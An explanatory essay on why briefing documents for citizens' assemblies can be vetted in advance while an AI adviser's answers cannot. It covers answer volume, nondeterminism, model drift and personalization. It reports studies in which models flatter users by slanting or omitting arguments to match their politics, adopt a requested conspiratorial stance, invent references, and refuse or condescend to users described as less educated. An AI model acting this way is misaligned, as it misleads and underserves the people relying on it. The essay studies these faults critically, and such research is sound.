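# Why briefing documents can be vetted in advance and an AI adviser's answers cannot

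## How is a briefing document vetted, and what does the vetting secure?

A mini-public is a group of citizens chosen by lot to learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgment. Governments, and lately technology companies, convene such groups to find out what the public would think if it had the time and the information. The members of a citizens' assembly usually meet over several weekends and finish by agreeing on recommendations. In a Deliberative Poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s, a random sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced material, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts, and then answers the questionnaire again. Fishkin and Luskin (2007), in *Deliberative polling*, treat the final answers as showing what the public would think if it knew much more and had talked to a wider range of people.

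Most participants arrive knowing little about the subject, so before anyone deliberates, the organisers give everyone the same fixed briefing document, which sets out the facts and the arguments for and against. Whoever writes the document could tilt the result. The standard protection is vetting, in which an advisory committee that includes people from opposing sides reads and corrects the document before it is used.

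Some organisers now also offer participants an AI adviser, a chatbot that answers their questions about the issue. It runs on a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece by probabilities learned from a large body of writing. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss such an "expert on tap", which could answer from a set of vetted documents or search the web. In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) gave participants in an American forum on AI glasses a chatbot that held only the forum's briefing materials, and 56.5 percent of them used it. An advisory committee had read those materials but not the chatbot's answers, which the chatbot wrote only when participants asked questions.

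### From first draft to participants

The organisers normally write the first draft, with outside help. *Informed Public Opinion About Foreign Policy* (Brady, Fishkin and Luskin, 2003) reports that the organisers of a Deliberative Poll on American foreign policy consulted prominent academics and former members of both Democratic and Republican administrations. Involve, a British charity that works on public participation, notes that a citizens' assembly sometimes appoints an expert lead to advise on the material and the choice of speakers.

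The draft then goes to the advisory committee. The Electoral Reform Society's *Background on Citizens Assemblies* says this committee is usually made up of independent experts and campaigners from both sides of the issue. According to the RSA, a British learned society, organisers of earlier UK assemblies also had an independent advisory group do part of the work of selecting and reviewing speakers and evidence, and members of the public may nominate speakers or submit evidence too.

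Involve wants briefing material to be accurate, comprehensive, balanced and unbiased, so a committee member can object that a figure is wrong, an option is missing, one side's case is weak or a phrase is loaded. Fishkin sets a demanding standard for balance in *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling*, where he asks for the strongest evidence-based arguments that anyone can find for and against each proposal. An opponent of a proposal can therefore object to a weak case against it even if every sentence in that case is true. This is the main reason for having opponents on the committee, because even thorough fact-checking can leave slant (a lean towards one side through selection, emphasis or wording) in place.

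In 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, put to a forum the proposal that a chatbot should use a person's past conversations to give better service, even if the person does not know. Suppose, for illustration, that the first draft of the briefing document gives convenience as the argument in favour and "some users may feel uncomfortable" as the argument against. A privacy campaigner on the committee would call discomfort about the weakest objection available, and would ask the drafters to add the risk that stored conversations leak. A product designer might reply that companies store conversations anyway, and ask for a sentence saying so. The draft gets longer and contains a little more that each of them dislikes, until neither has anything to add.

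Fishkin requires a balanced board, but his criteria don't provide for a vote, a veto or a referee if the board cannot agree. If two members cite rival studies, the organisers can print both and attribute each. But if members disagree about whether a subject belongs in the document at all, someone has to decide, and that will normally be the organisers, because they control the drafting. A member who loses can still complain in public or resign, which gives the organisers some reason to compromise.

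Participants receive the document only after they have answered the first questionnaire. Involve considers it essential for an assembly to publish its briefing materials in full, along with the membership of the advisory group, the speaker lists and the agendas. The transparency principle in DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly* also covers evidence submissions and recordings of speakers. Oxford City Council put the pre-reading and the speakers' presentations from its citizens' assembly on net zero emissions online, so anyone can see what the members were given.

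Records of the corrections are hard to find. Finished material like Oxford's does not show which sentences an adviser struck out or which objections the organisers rejected, and Involve's criterion of openness does not cover drafts or comments. Outsiders usually have to rely on the organisers' word about whether vetting changed anything.

### The 2023 Meta Community Forum

Meta ran the forum that discussed the proposal about past conversations in October 2023, with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy. The forum asked participants what principles should guide how AI chatbots deal with users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group of 1,108 people who answered the two surveys but received no briefing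 and did not join the discussions.

The agenda had 38 policy proposals on questions ranging from whether a chatbot must disclose that it is a bot to whether it should tailor its replies to the user's online activity. Each came with background material and arguments for and against. A reporter from Democracy Technologies, an outlet that Meta invited to observe, describes a 50-page information pack and two online sessions of roughly three hours each. The organisers also supplied the briefing as video, which Fishkin recommends so that less literate participants can take part fully.

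Chang and colleagues give the vetting one sentence in their account of the design, saying that a "distinguished Advisory Committee" vetted the briefing materials and provided many of the experts. Whether the committee included opposing sides matters more than whether it was distinguished. An unofficial copy of an NBC News story, NBC News Clone's *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*, reports that Meta and Stanford named neither the committee's members nor the experts. If that second-hand report is right, a reader could not tell from the published study whether opposing sides were represented. Meta said a little more about its earlier forum. *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) describes outside advisers with expertise in content moderation, virtual reality and freedom of expression, who checked the material for neutrality. But experts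 in these fields may still share a view, and then nobody on the committee has a motive to look for slant in favor of it.

So the Forum is a good example of the format of vetting and a rather poor one of its transparency. The format is what matters for the comparison with an AI adviser, and it rests on five conditions:

1. The text is finite. A 50-page pack has a last page, and a committee member can read every sentence of it in an evening or two.
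2. The text is finished before use. The committee's corrections go in before any participant opens the document, and what the committee approved is what people read.
3. Everyone gets the same text. One correction serves all the participants at once, and people who argue in a small group have the same facts and arguments to refer to.
4. A reader can judge balance over the whole. Taken alone, a list of arguments against a proposal is one-sided, as it should be, because the arguments in favour stand next to it. Only someone who sees both lists, and all 38 pairs of them, can say whether the document leans.
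5. Anyone can check the text afterwards. A journalist or a losing side can go back to the wording and look for the fault, provided that the organisers publish it or at least keep it.

These conditions depend on each other. A member who reads all fifty pages in August has approved very little if staff can rewrite page 30 in October. A text kept on file is of limited use to a critic if half the participants read a different text.

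In practice, participants do not all take in exactly the same material. The Forum ran in Portuguese, German, Spanish and English, so there were presumably four versions of the pack, besides the videos. Chang and colleagues treat the event as four separate deliberations, which reduces the problem. But they write only that participants "had the opportunity" to review the material, and some will have skimmed it. Still, a translation or a video is also finite and finished, and a bilingual reader can compare it with the original.

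Giving all participants the same text also helps people interpret the results. Fishkin and Luskin use the difference between the first and last questionnaires to estimate the effect of the entire process, including what participants read and thought about before the weekend. If a shift in opinion looks suspicious, a critic can search the document they were given for a cause.

Vetting secures a fairly modest guarantee about procedure. People with a reason to find fault have read every sentence and had the chance to object while the organisers could still change it. A participant who has no time to check the material can therefore rely on an opponent having checked it, though the document may still contain errors or leave things out.

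### The half of the process that nobody vets

Fishkin acknowledges that briefing materials cannot anticipate every question or worry the public will have, so he requires that small groups be able to question competing experts. In the 2023 Forum, groups of about 8 to 12 people talked by video on a platform whose software managed the queue of speakers and moved the group through the proposals. Near the end of each discussion, the software helped the group formulate its key questions. The groups voted on the questions, and a panel of six experts answered them in a plenary session.

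No committee reads an expert's answer before the audience hears it, but two safeguards take the place of vetting. Everyone hears the same answer, so any error or spin is at least public, and people can discuss it afterwards. A rival expert on the same panel can also reply immediately, before the audience comes to accept the first answer.

How well the second safeguard works depends on who the rivals are. Brady and colleagues report that speakers at the 2003 poll on foreign policy included Peter Brookes of the conservative Heritage Foundation and Kevin Martin of the campaign group Peace Action. For the final session, the Bush administration chose Richard Haass of the State Department as its spokesman, and the organisers chose Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's former national security adviser, to oppose him. The media had access to all the sessions. The plenary speakers at a later Deliberative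 Poll on climate and energy included representatives of the oil and gas industry, according to Stanford University.

Rival panellists can still miss errors. One of them has to notice the mistake, know the correct answer and get a chance to speak, and nobody will correct a mistake that the whole panel shares. Where the committee that vetted the text also supplies many of the speakers, as in the Forum, the speakers may well share the committee's blind spots. Panels also have too little time to answer everyone. The climate poll had 104 small groups, and no panel could have answered even one question from each in a sitting. Participants whose questions lose the vote get no answer, so an adviser that answers everybody would understandably appeal to organisers.

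### Who chooses, and what the ratings prove

Committee members can object to what a draft contains and to any omissions they notice, but they usually join too late to change the question. Democracy Technologies reports that Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the topics for the 2023 Forum together with the team at Stanford. The same article cites Canning Malkin, who studies how citizens' assemblies get their agendas. Malkin argues that public bodies fit deliberation to the politics of the moment, and so limit its breadth before anyone has selected experts or participants. A company that consults the public about its own products has at least as strong a reason to limit the discussion. Even perfectly balanced arguments on each of 38 proposals would not reveal that another proposal had been left out.

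The choice of facts matters too, even when nobody disputes them. Brady and colleagues concede that how much the outcome depends on the briefing and the experts is "a central issue", and they don't claim to have a final answer. In their own results, support for more foreign aid rose from 20 to 53 percent, which they attribute to participants learning how little the United States spends on it. That fact is true and clearly relevant, but someone had to decide that it deserved attention, and a different true fact, such as one about aid that failed, might have lowered support.

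Vetting also does not control what people take in. The vetted briefing for the 2025 forum on AI glasses covered the technology's limitations. The share of participants who could pick out the right definition of a language model's "hallucination", meaning false output that reads as plausible, rose from 38.4 percent before the event to 55.0 percent after it. The other 45 percent could not identify the fault they would most need to watch for in a chatbot.

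Organisers often answer doubts about bias by pointing to participants' ratings. When an audience member at a webinar on the climate poll asked how Stanford ensured that the material and the experts' answers were unbiased, the team replied that it had vetted the material with diverse experts and that "the proof is in the evaluations by participants". The briefing materials had helped 83 percent of participants clarify their positions, by their own rating, with figures of 88 percent among Democrats, 75 percent among independents and 80 percent among Republicans.

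The ratings are useful evidence of balance, but they do not prove it. A document that struck one party as propaganda would probably not score 80 percent with its members. The ratings for the plenary sessions, which 87 percent of Democrats but only 67 percent of Republicans found valuable, suggest that such questions can detect some partisan unease. But participants were rating how much the material had helped them, and a skilfully slanted text can also help people reach a clear position. Stanford says that it also asked directly whether the briefing papers were balanced, which is a better question, but the people answering it were mostly new to the subject. They could compare the arguments in the papers with each other, but they were unlikely to notice that an argument they had never heard was missing. The committee needs opponents to catch that kind of omission.

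High ratings can also coexist with suspicion. At the 2025 forum, 87 percent of participants called the event valuable, but 20 percent agreed that the discussion platform, the software that ran the small groups, had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Participants rated the small groups, the issue guide, the plenary session and the event as a whole, but not the chatbot.

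## Why can an AI adviser's answers not be read and approved in the same way?

A committee could vet a briefing document that a language model had written, because all five conditions of vetting would still hold. In a small trial described in *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions*, Mowbray, a former master's student in public policy at the University of Bath, had ChatGPT write briefing material for imagined citizens' assemblies. The drafts on assisted dying helpfully summarised the ethical and legal considerations, and Mowbray sees plain language as one of the technology's clear strengths.

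The drafts contained no case studies or personal testimony, although participants in deliberation typically rely on telling each other stories. The suggested reading often included papers and websites that did not exist. ChatGPT also tended to adopt the stance of the request. When Mowbray asked for a conspiratorial account of 15-minute cities (the planning idea that people should have shops, schools and doctors close to home), it produced a plausible one.

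A committee can deal with every one of these faults in a draft. Members can look up the references, add testimony and strike out a loaded paragraph. They can also correct each other. Mowbray lists the British government's "Net Zero Strategy" among the invented sources, but the government published a strategy under that name in October 2021. Other readers can catch a careful reader's mistake like this one because the sentence is still there to check.

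Mowbray distinguishes this use of a language model from another, in which participants question the model as they would an expert. Each answer then depends on a question that nobody has asked yet when the committee meets, so the committee cannot read and approve it beforehand.

### How much text there would be to read

Ash, Galletta and Opocher, in *BallotBot*, give usage counts for a chatbot that 732 California voters used in a study of three measures on the state's November 2024 ballot. On average each voter sent it about nine questions of 12 words, and it replied with 96 words each time. The total takes three lines of arithmetic:

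- 732 voters × 9 questions = 6,588 answers
- 6,588 answers × 96 words = 632,448 words
- 632,448 words ÷ 240 words a minute = 2,635 minutes, or about 44 hours

The official voter guide, which supplied the chatbot's information, covers the three measures in four or five pages each, or 12 to 15 pages in total. At 500 words a page, a committee member could read those pages in about half an hour.

Each reviewer would need 44 hours just to read the answers. Spending two more minutes on each answer to check a figure or look for a missing argument would add 220 hours. Ten reviewers could divide the answers and finish reading in an afternoon. But then a reviewer who opposes rent control, the subject of one of the three measures, would see only about a tenth of the answers on it, and nobody could judge whether the answers as a whole leaned one way.

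A real mini-public might produce less text per person. Ash and colleagues paid their participants for correct answers to a quiz about the measures, which gave them a reason to ask many questions, often the same ones. At the 2025 forum on AI glasses, little more than half of the participants used the chatbot. But even half the BallotBot total would take 22 hours to read. Reviewers also couldn't safely skip near-duplicates, since one of two similar answers may leave out an objection that the other includes.

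An AI adviser also writes more when more people take part. Meta's 2023 forum would have needed the same 50-page pack for 15 people or for 15,000. If its 1,545 participants had used an adviser as heavily as the Californians did, the adviser would have written about 13,900 answers, which would take 93 hours to read. None of that text would have existed before the event, when a committee could still have corrected it.

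### Listing the questions in advance

To have an AI adviser's answers approved in advance, organisers would have to predict the questions, generate the answers and give those to the committee. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tried to write a thorough list of questions about one election for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. Their 573 questions about the presidential race ranged from the candidates' positions to the safeguards against fraud. They put each question in 22 ways, once plainly and 21 times with an addition such as "Explain your reasoning", which made 12,606 questions. They limited the variations because each one added to the cost, but still spent 33,482 dollars on sending the list to 12 models almost every day for about four months.

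All 12,606 were opening questions. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list kept them from adapting their questions to the models' responses. But people in a conversation adapt their questions all the time, and this is much of the appeal. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), an interview study of a chatbot for voters, one user liked steering the conversation to exactly what they were curious about. Another contrasted the chatbot with an ordinary voting advice application, a questionnaire that matches people to parties, where the user reads about an issue and clicks a button.

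Follow-up questions multiply the number of conversations to check. If the organisers can foresee 100 opening questions, and every answer leaves a participant with ten sensible things to ask next, there are 100 × 10 two-question conversations, 100 × 10 × 10 three-question conversations, and so on. The table gives the totals for this case and for a much more cautious guess of three follow-ups per answer.

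| Questions in the conversation | Conversations with 3 follow-ups per answer | Conversations with 10 follow-ups per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 900 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 8,100 | 1,000,000 |
| 9 | 656,100 | 10,000,000,000 |

BallotBot conversations averaged nine questions. Even on the cautious guess, a reviewer would need about 4,400 hours, more than two years of full-time work, to read only the last answer of each nine-question conversation.

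Most of these conversations would never take place, and many would end in much the same answer, but the organisers still cannot consider each question on its own. Chatbot software normally passes the earlier conversation to the model along with each new question, because many follow-ups make no sense without it. For example, "And who would pay for that?" refers to one cost after an exchange about storing people's past conversations and to another after an exchange about checking users' ages. A list of a few hundred questions might do if each answer depended only on the latest question, but a committee cannot approve an answer to this one without knowing which cost the participant means.

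### Why the same question gets different answers

The same adviser can also give different answers to the same words on different occasions, but the table allows for only one answer per conversation.

Answers vary partly by design, because the software usually draws each next piece of text (a token, meaning a word or part of a word) at random, according to the model's probabilities. Suppose an answer about Meta's proposal has reached the words "Critics worry that stored conversations could", and the model gives "leak" a probability of 60 percent, "reveal" 25 percent and "influence" 15 percent. The word drawn determines which criticism the participant reads about, because the model calculates all later probabilities from the text so far. Even if the most likely word had a 90 percent chance at every step, the software would pick it every time in a 96-word answer only about once in 25,000 attempts.

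Much of the variation is harmless rewording, but not all of it. *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report by the European civil liberties group Liberties, describes a test during Hungary's 2026 election campaign. Researchers gave ChatGPT and Gemini the exact positions of each of five parties, presented as a voter's own views. They asked either whom to vote for or how closely the views matched each party, and repeated every request ten times in clean sessions, for a total of 200 answers. Given the views of the governing party, Fidesz, ChatGPT put the match with another party, MSZP, at 25–35 percent in one answer and 60–70 percent in another answer to the same prompt. When given the views of the opposition party Tisza and asked for advice, Gemini mentioned Tisza in only seven of ten answers. In *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?*, a later summary of the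 study, Simon adds that the list of parties in the answers also changed often.

Liberties tested the free public versions of both chatbots and did not control their settings, so these figures do not show how much of the variation came from random draws. A programmer who connects to a model directly can usually turn the draws off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software pick the most likely token every time. In theory, the same input then always gives the same text. *LLMs as voting advice machines*, a test of 12 models on American voting advice, used this setting for all 1,440 answers, but identical prompts still sometimes produced different outputs.

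*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the engineer Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, traces the explanation to how servers do arithmetic. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits of precision, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. But if the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 plus 8, which rounds to 1,010. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. The number of other people using the service can therefore change the last digits of the model's calculations. The model usually still picks the same token, but if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one it picks, and the rest of the answer continues from that token.

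Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open model, with temperature set to zero. The replies came in 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. They were all identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

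Both birthplaces are correct, and no committee would object to either, but in an answer about a policy the near-tie could be between two arguments. The dependence on traffic is also a problem for a mini-public that runs its own server. The organisers would probably test the adviser when few people were using it, and then hundreds of participants would send their questions within the same hour. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors can change the answers too. These differences are worst in reasoning models, because they write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which gives an early rounding difference more text to affect.

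Earlier turns in a conversation can also affect an answer that ought to stay the same. If one participant asks three questions about leaks, another asks three about convenience, and both then ask for the main arguments on each side, the model receives a different text in each case, so its probabilities differ from the first word of the answer. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that interaction history often makes a model more inclined to tell users what they appear to want to hear. Organisers cannot simply remove the history, because follow-up questions depend on it.

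### When the model changes during the event

The company behind the adviser may replace the model between one weekend of a citizens' assembly and the next. Cen and colleagues' near-daily questioning from July to November 2024 could detect such a change. They converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, and measured how far each day's answer lay from the average answer to the same question. GPT-4o's answers shifted abruptly at the start of October, when OpenAI switched the name "gpt-4o" from its May version to its August version. An assembly that used the model under that name in both September and October would have been advised by two different versions.

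Asking for a dated version should prevent this, but the same data contain an unexplained case. On 3 September the answers of several Claude and GPT models shifted together, including those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had requested by its date. Two rival companies are unlikely to have altered their models on the same day, so the cause may lie in the study's own software, particularly as the researchers also switched to a new Perplexity model that day. Cen and colleagues could not identify the cause, so the case is weak evidence that dated versions drift and better evidence that an outsider who notices a change may be unable to tell what caused it.

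The change was mild. When asked how men and women would vote, Claude typically declined to predict both before and after 3 September. Before that date, it typically added that Kamala Harris was not currently the Democratic nominee, and afterwards that her nomination was not confirmed. Both statements were wrong, because Harris had become the nominee in August.

Some of the day-to-day variation would bother a committee more. Gemini 1.0 Pro, with temperature at zero and no internet access, was asked about recent stories that might affect Joe Biden's chances. One day its answer featured the investigation into his son's business dealings, and on a later day it listed classified documents, his age and the economy. Both answers may be accurate, but the difference in what they include can be enough to produce slant. Cen and colleagues ruled out randomness as the cause because the temperature was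 zero. That inference now looks hasty given Thinking Machines Lab's findings on server traffic, although neither study tested whether traffic explains these answers.

An adviser that searches the web may also change its answers when new material is published. Arab News' *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, a report on the 2026 midterm elections, describes how Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated a false allegation about a Senate candidate when the monitoring organisation NewsGuard tested them. When the news agency AFP tried again, after fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, the chatbots cited the fact-checkers. The second answer was better, but a committee that had approved the adviser on the basis of either answer would have been relying on what other people had published that week.

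### Could engineers make the answers repeatable?

The causes of variation in an AI adviser's answers can largely be removed. BallotBot already ran on a date-stamped version of its model, and an adviser that doesn't search the web isn't affected by changing web pages. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of the additions no longer depends on batch size. When it repeated the Feynman test, all 1,000 replies were identical.

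Repeatable software is slower. On a smaller model and a single processor, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds after an improvement. A mini-public could easily tolerate that delay. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers then built the same approach into SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. Organisers who run an open model on a server they control can install such software, while those who rent a model from a company depend on what the company offers. The repeatable software also doesn't guarantee the same result on a different processor or with a different version of the software, so an auditor would need to keep the whole set-up, along with the adviser's instructions, any documents it used and the full conversation.

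A saved transcript shows critics what a participant read, but an adviser that always gave the same answer to the same input would also let them experiment. A critic who suspected that the word "surveillance" had tilted an answer could replace it with "data collection", run the conversation again, and know that any difference came from the wording. With an ordinary adviser, the critic would need many runs of each version to separate the effect of the word from chance.

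But a repeatable adviser can still receive as many different conversations as before, so the table above still applies. Approving the answer to one question also doesn't cover the same question in other words. Repeatability guarantees the same output only for the same input, and a reworded question is a new input that may get a different answer.

*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025) illustrates how much the wording of a request can matter. It tested WAHLWEISE, a chatbot for Germany's 2025 federal election, by comparing its account of the parties' positions with the positions the parties had agreed for the Wahl-O-Mat, an established voting advice tool. The researchers worded the same request in two ways and started a new chat each time so that earlier turns could not affect the answers. With one wording, the chatbot's account matched the official positions in 26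 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the party. With the other, it matched in 47 to 58 percent. The researchers expected some difference from the wordings they chose, and they counted refusals and missing information as neutral positions, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, a committee that had checked only the better wording would have overestimated the chatbot's accuracy. Software that always gave the same answer to the same wording would have repeated the errors under both wordings.

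An answer can also be consistent and wrong. In the Hungarian test, researchers gave ChatGPT the exact views of the Tisza party ten times and asked for voting advice, and it never named Tisza as the main option. Repeating the question would not have exposed the error. The researchers noticed it because they knew whose views they had entered, but a participant who asks an adviser for information usually has no correct answer to compare it with.

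An AI adviser's answers are also harder to correct. When the privacy campaigner on an advisory committee gets a sentence about leaks added to page 12 of a briefing document, page 30 doesn't change. To add the same point to an AI adviser's answers, the organisers would have to change its instructions, its documents or the model itself. Any of these changes could also alter an answer about age checks that the committee had already read and accepted. The committee would have to reread that answer and, in principle, all the others.

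Organisers could avoid the problem by writing the answers in advance. They might draft replies to 200 likely questions, let the committee correct them, and have the software display the closest match to each participant's question. The committee could vet this as it vets any other text, because it would be a searchable briefing document. But a participant whose question was not among the 200 would get a reply to a different question or no reply, much like participants whose questions lose the vote before a plenary session.

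## What changes when answers are fitted to the person asking?

With 200 prepared replies, everyone who asks about costs reads the same paragraph. Much of the appeal of an AI adviser is that it can answer a retired nurse and a law student differently. Personalization is any change in an answer caused by who is asking, how they ask or what they said before.

Most personalization comes from the questions participants ask. Someone who asks what a tram line would cost gets an answer about costs, as they should. Answers may also depend on what the system remembers or infers about the participant. Many commercial chatbots store notes on their users between conversations, and even a chatbot without memory can pick up hints about age, schooling or politics from the way a person writes. A third source is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear. If a participant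 writes "This tram looks like a waste of money. What are the arguments?", a sycophantic answer gives more space to the arguments against the tram.

Organisers can switch off the adviser's memory and withhold participants' names and survey answers from it. Sycophancy is harder to remove, because it comes from the model's training and a single remark can trigger it. Participants' questions will also shape the answers they get, and nobody can prevent that without removing the adviser.

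### The same question from different people

Researchers isolate the effect of the person asking by keeping the question fixed and changing only what the model is told about that person. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models the 500 survey questions that divided Democrats and Republicans most. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the questions, depending on the model. When the researchers added the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85 and 93 percent.

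Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. Even with no introduction, the models picked the answer typical of Democrats 75 percent of the time, so they may already have been adapting to an imagined asker. But the introduction could also work as an instruction to answer like a conservative, and the researchers accept that this probably explains part of the shift. Their multiple-choice questions also asked for the model's own view, which an adviser to a mini-public should not give.

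Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, came closer to an adviser's work by having 13 models write short commentaries on 450 invented news items. Each item contained evidence for both sides. In one, stricter air-quality rules had raised investment in renewable energy by 22 percent and companies' compliance costs by 12 percent. The models saw the item alone, or with a description of the user's political type, or with a paragraph in which the user argued for one side, or with both. Three language models, two of them from the same 13, then judged the commentaries, with these results:

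| What the model knew about the user | Commentaries that left out one side's facts or arguments | Commentaries that treated one position as the only defensible one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 18% |
| Political type | 20% | 30% |
| Stated opinion | 28% | 38% |
| Both | 39% | 49% |

The middle column matters most for a mini-public, because fact-checking would not catch these omissions. These rates probably overstate the problem for a well-instructed adviser, since the researchers asked the models for "an opinion". The judging was also rough. When people rated 100 of the commentaries, their scores for political lean correlated only moderately with the judges' scores (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement).

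The models differed greatly in which details about a user changed their answers. Llama 3.3's answers changed a lot in response to a stated opinion and much less in response to a political type. Kimi K2.5 showed the reverse pattern, and its answers even moved away from opinions that users stated. When a user was described as a committed conservative but had just argued for a left-leaning position, its answers shifted to the right. A participant whose views are unusual for their background might therefore get answers fitted to the background.

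In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same yes-or-no questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots, without describing the user. One question was whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent. Llama 3 and Qwen3 leaned more towards the answer that Americans associate with conservatives when the earlier conversation came from an older person, and towards the liberal answer when it came from a woman. Averaged over all the questions, though, the effects of gender and ethnicity were small, at around 0.1 or less on the study's log-odds scale. An effect of 0.1 would change an even chance of "yes" by two or three percentage points. Some of the earlier conversations were about values or controversies, so the models may have reacted to what people had said and not only to how they wrote.

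A longer history gives a model more information about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* describes a study in which 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then gave other models either the full chat histories or short profiles drawn from them. With a profile, agreement with the user in personal advice rose by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change significantly for GPT 5.1. The researchers tested only two models on explanations of political topics, and the answers moved towards the user's perspective only if the model could infer the user's politics. Of the students, 71 percent rated GPT 4.1 Mini's understanding of their political views at least somewhat accurate, and 45 percent rated Claude Sonnet 4's that way.

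Some evidence also counts against a general effect. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine models on exam questions to which the user had suggested a wrong answer. Personal information about the user did not significantly change how often the models agreed with the wrong answer in eight of the nine models for philosophy and seven for law. The user's stated opinion lowered accuracy with or without the personal information. Exam questions have a correct answer, but a question such as "What are the main concerns?" lets the model choose what to include, so personal information may influence those answers more.

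### Education and language

Participants drawn by lot include people with little formal education, and an adviser should serve them at least as well as the rest. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) gives reason to check that it does. The researchers placed a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all did worse when the biography described someone with little schooling or a non-native speaker of English. Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11 percent of questions from users described as both, against 3.6 percent when there was no biography. In some refusals, it condescendingly explained that the subject lay outside the user's life experience.

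Companies have since replaced these models, and the researchers concede that their invented biographies were partly caricatures. Participants are unlikely to introduce themselves that way. But the people those biographies were meant to represent would be the least able to notice a worse answer.

Answers can also depend on the language of the question. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the balance of answers about the war in Ukraine changed between languages, including English, Ukrainian, Russian and Chinese, and that the pattern recurred in three models. Such comparisons are hard to do well because machine translation can change the stance of a question, as *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) points out. That paper also cites work in which the effect of language depended on the question. An assembly that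 works in two languages would have to check its own questions in both.

### True answers, opposite pictures

An AI adviser with no memory and no sycophancy could still leave participants with one-sided information. Suppose a town asks a citizens' assembly whether to replace the parking on its main street with trees. The briefing document lists eight true points, four in favour and four against. Maria, who owns a shop on the street, and David, who cycles there with his children, skip the document and ask an AI adviser instead.

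| Maria asks about | She learns that | David asks about | He learns that |
|---|---|---|---|
| The price | The work costs 4 million euros | Accidents | Engineers expect fewer collisions |
| Parking | 60 spaces go | Cycling | The street gets a separate bike lane |
| The building work | It lasts two years | Noise | Traffic noise falls |
| Deliveries | Vans must stop round the corner | Summer heat | The trees shade the pavement |

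Maria now knows every point against the plan and none in favour, and David the reverse. Neither of them asked a loaded question, and a committee member who checked the eight answers one by one would find nothing to correct. Someone who added them up would find four points on each side and might well report that the adviser was perfectly balanced, but the balance appears only when both participants' answers are combined.

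If Maria had read four of the eight points at random, the chance that all four came from the same side would have been 2 in 70, or about 3 percent. But people ask about what already worries or attracts them, so their questions tend to bring up points from one side. Someone with a document can also read only the list of objections, but they have at least seen that there is another list, while Maria can't tell from her conversation what is missing.

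Balancing each answer, so that Maria reads "60 spaces go, but engineers expect fewer collisions", would help her, but it works badly for plain questions of fact. The number of parking spaces has no opposing side, so the adviser would have to choose a counterpoint, and that choice could itself introduce slant. After four questions, Maria would have read either the same counterpoint four times or four different ones that the adviser had selected.

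An adviser could instead keep a list of the main subjects and tell Maria, after her third question about disruption, that she hasn't yet asked about safety. That seems better, and a committee could approve the list in advance. The reminder would also be personalized, because it would depend on her earlier questions.

### What the group no longer shares

Maria and David can still tell each other what they have learned. A group whose members arrive with different facts may cover more of the issue than one whose members all read the same summary. But this works only if Maria remembers her answers, repeats them accurately and thinks them worth mentioning.

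Suppose the adviser wrongly told Maria that the plan removes 160 spaces. If the error had been in a briefing document, any member of the assembly could have noticed it, and one correction would have reached everyone. If Maria repeats the figure in her group, David may doubt it, but he can't correct it unless he has the right number. If she keeps it to herself, it can affect her vote without anyone finding out. A rival expert who could contradict a wrong answer in a plenary session can't rebut one that only Maria has seen.

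Participants' own mistakes are a related problem. In a group, somebody may say "No, that's wrong," but language models are often less clear. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), English, German and Chinese speakers rated the accuracy of a statement before and after reading a model's response to it. Most forms of correction did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate. The study focused on indirect corrections and corrections mixed with agreement.

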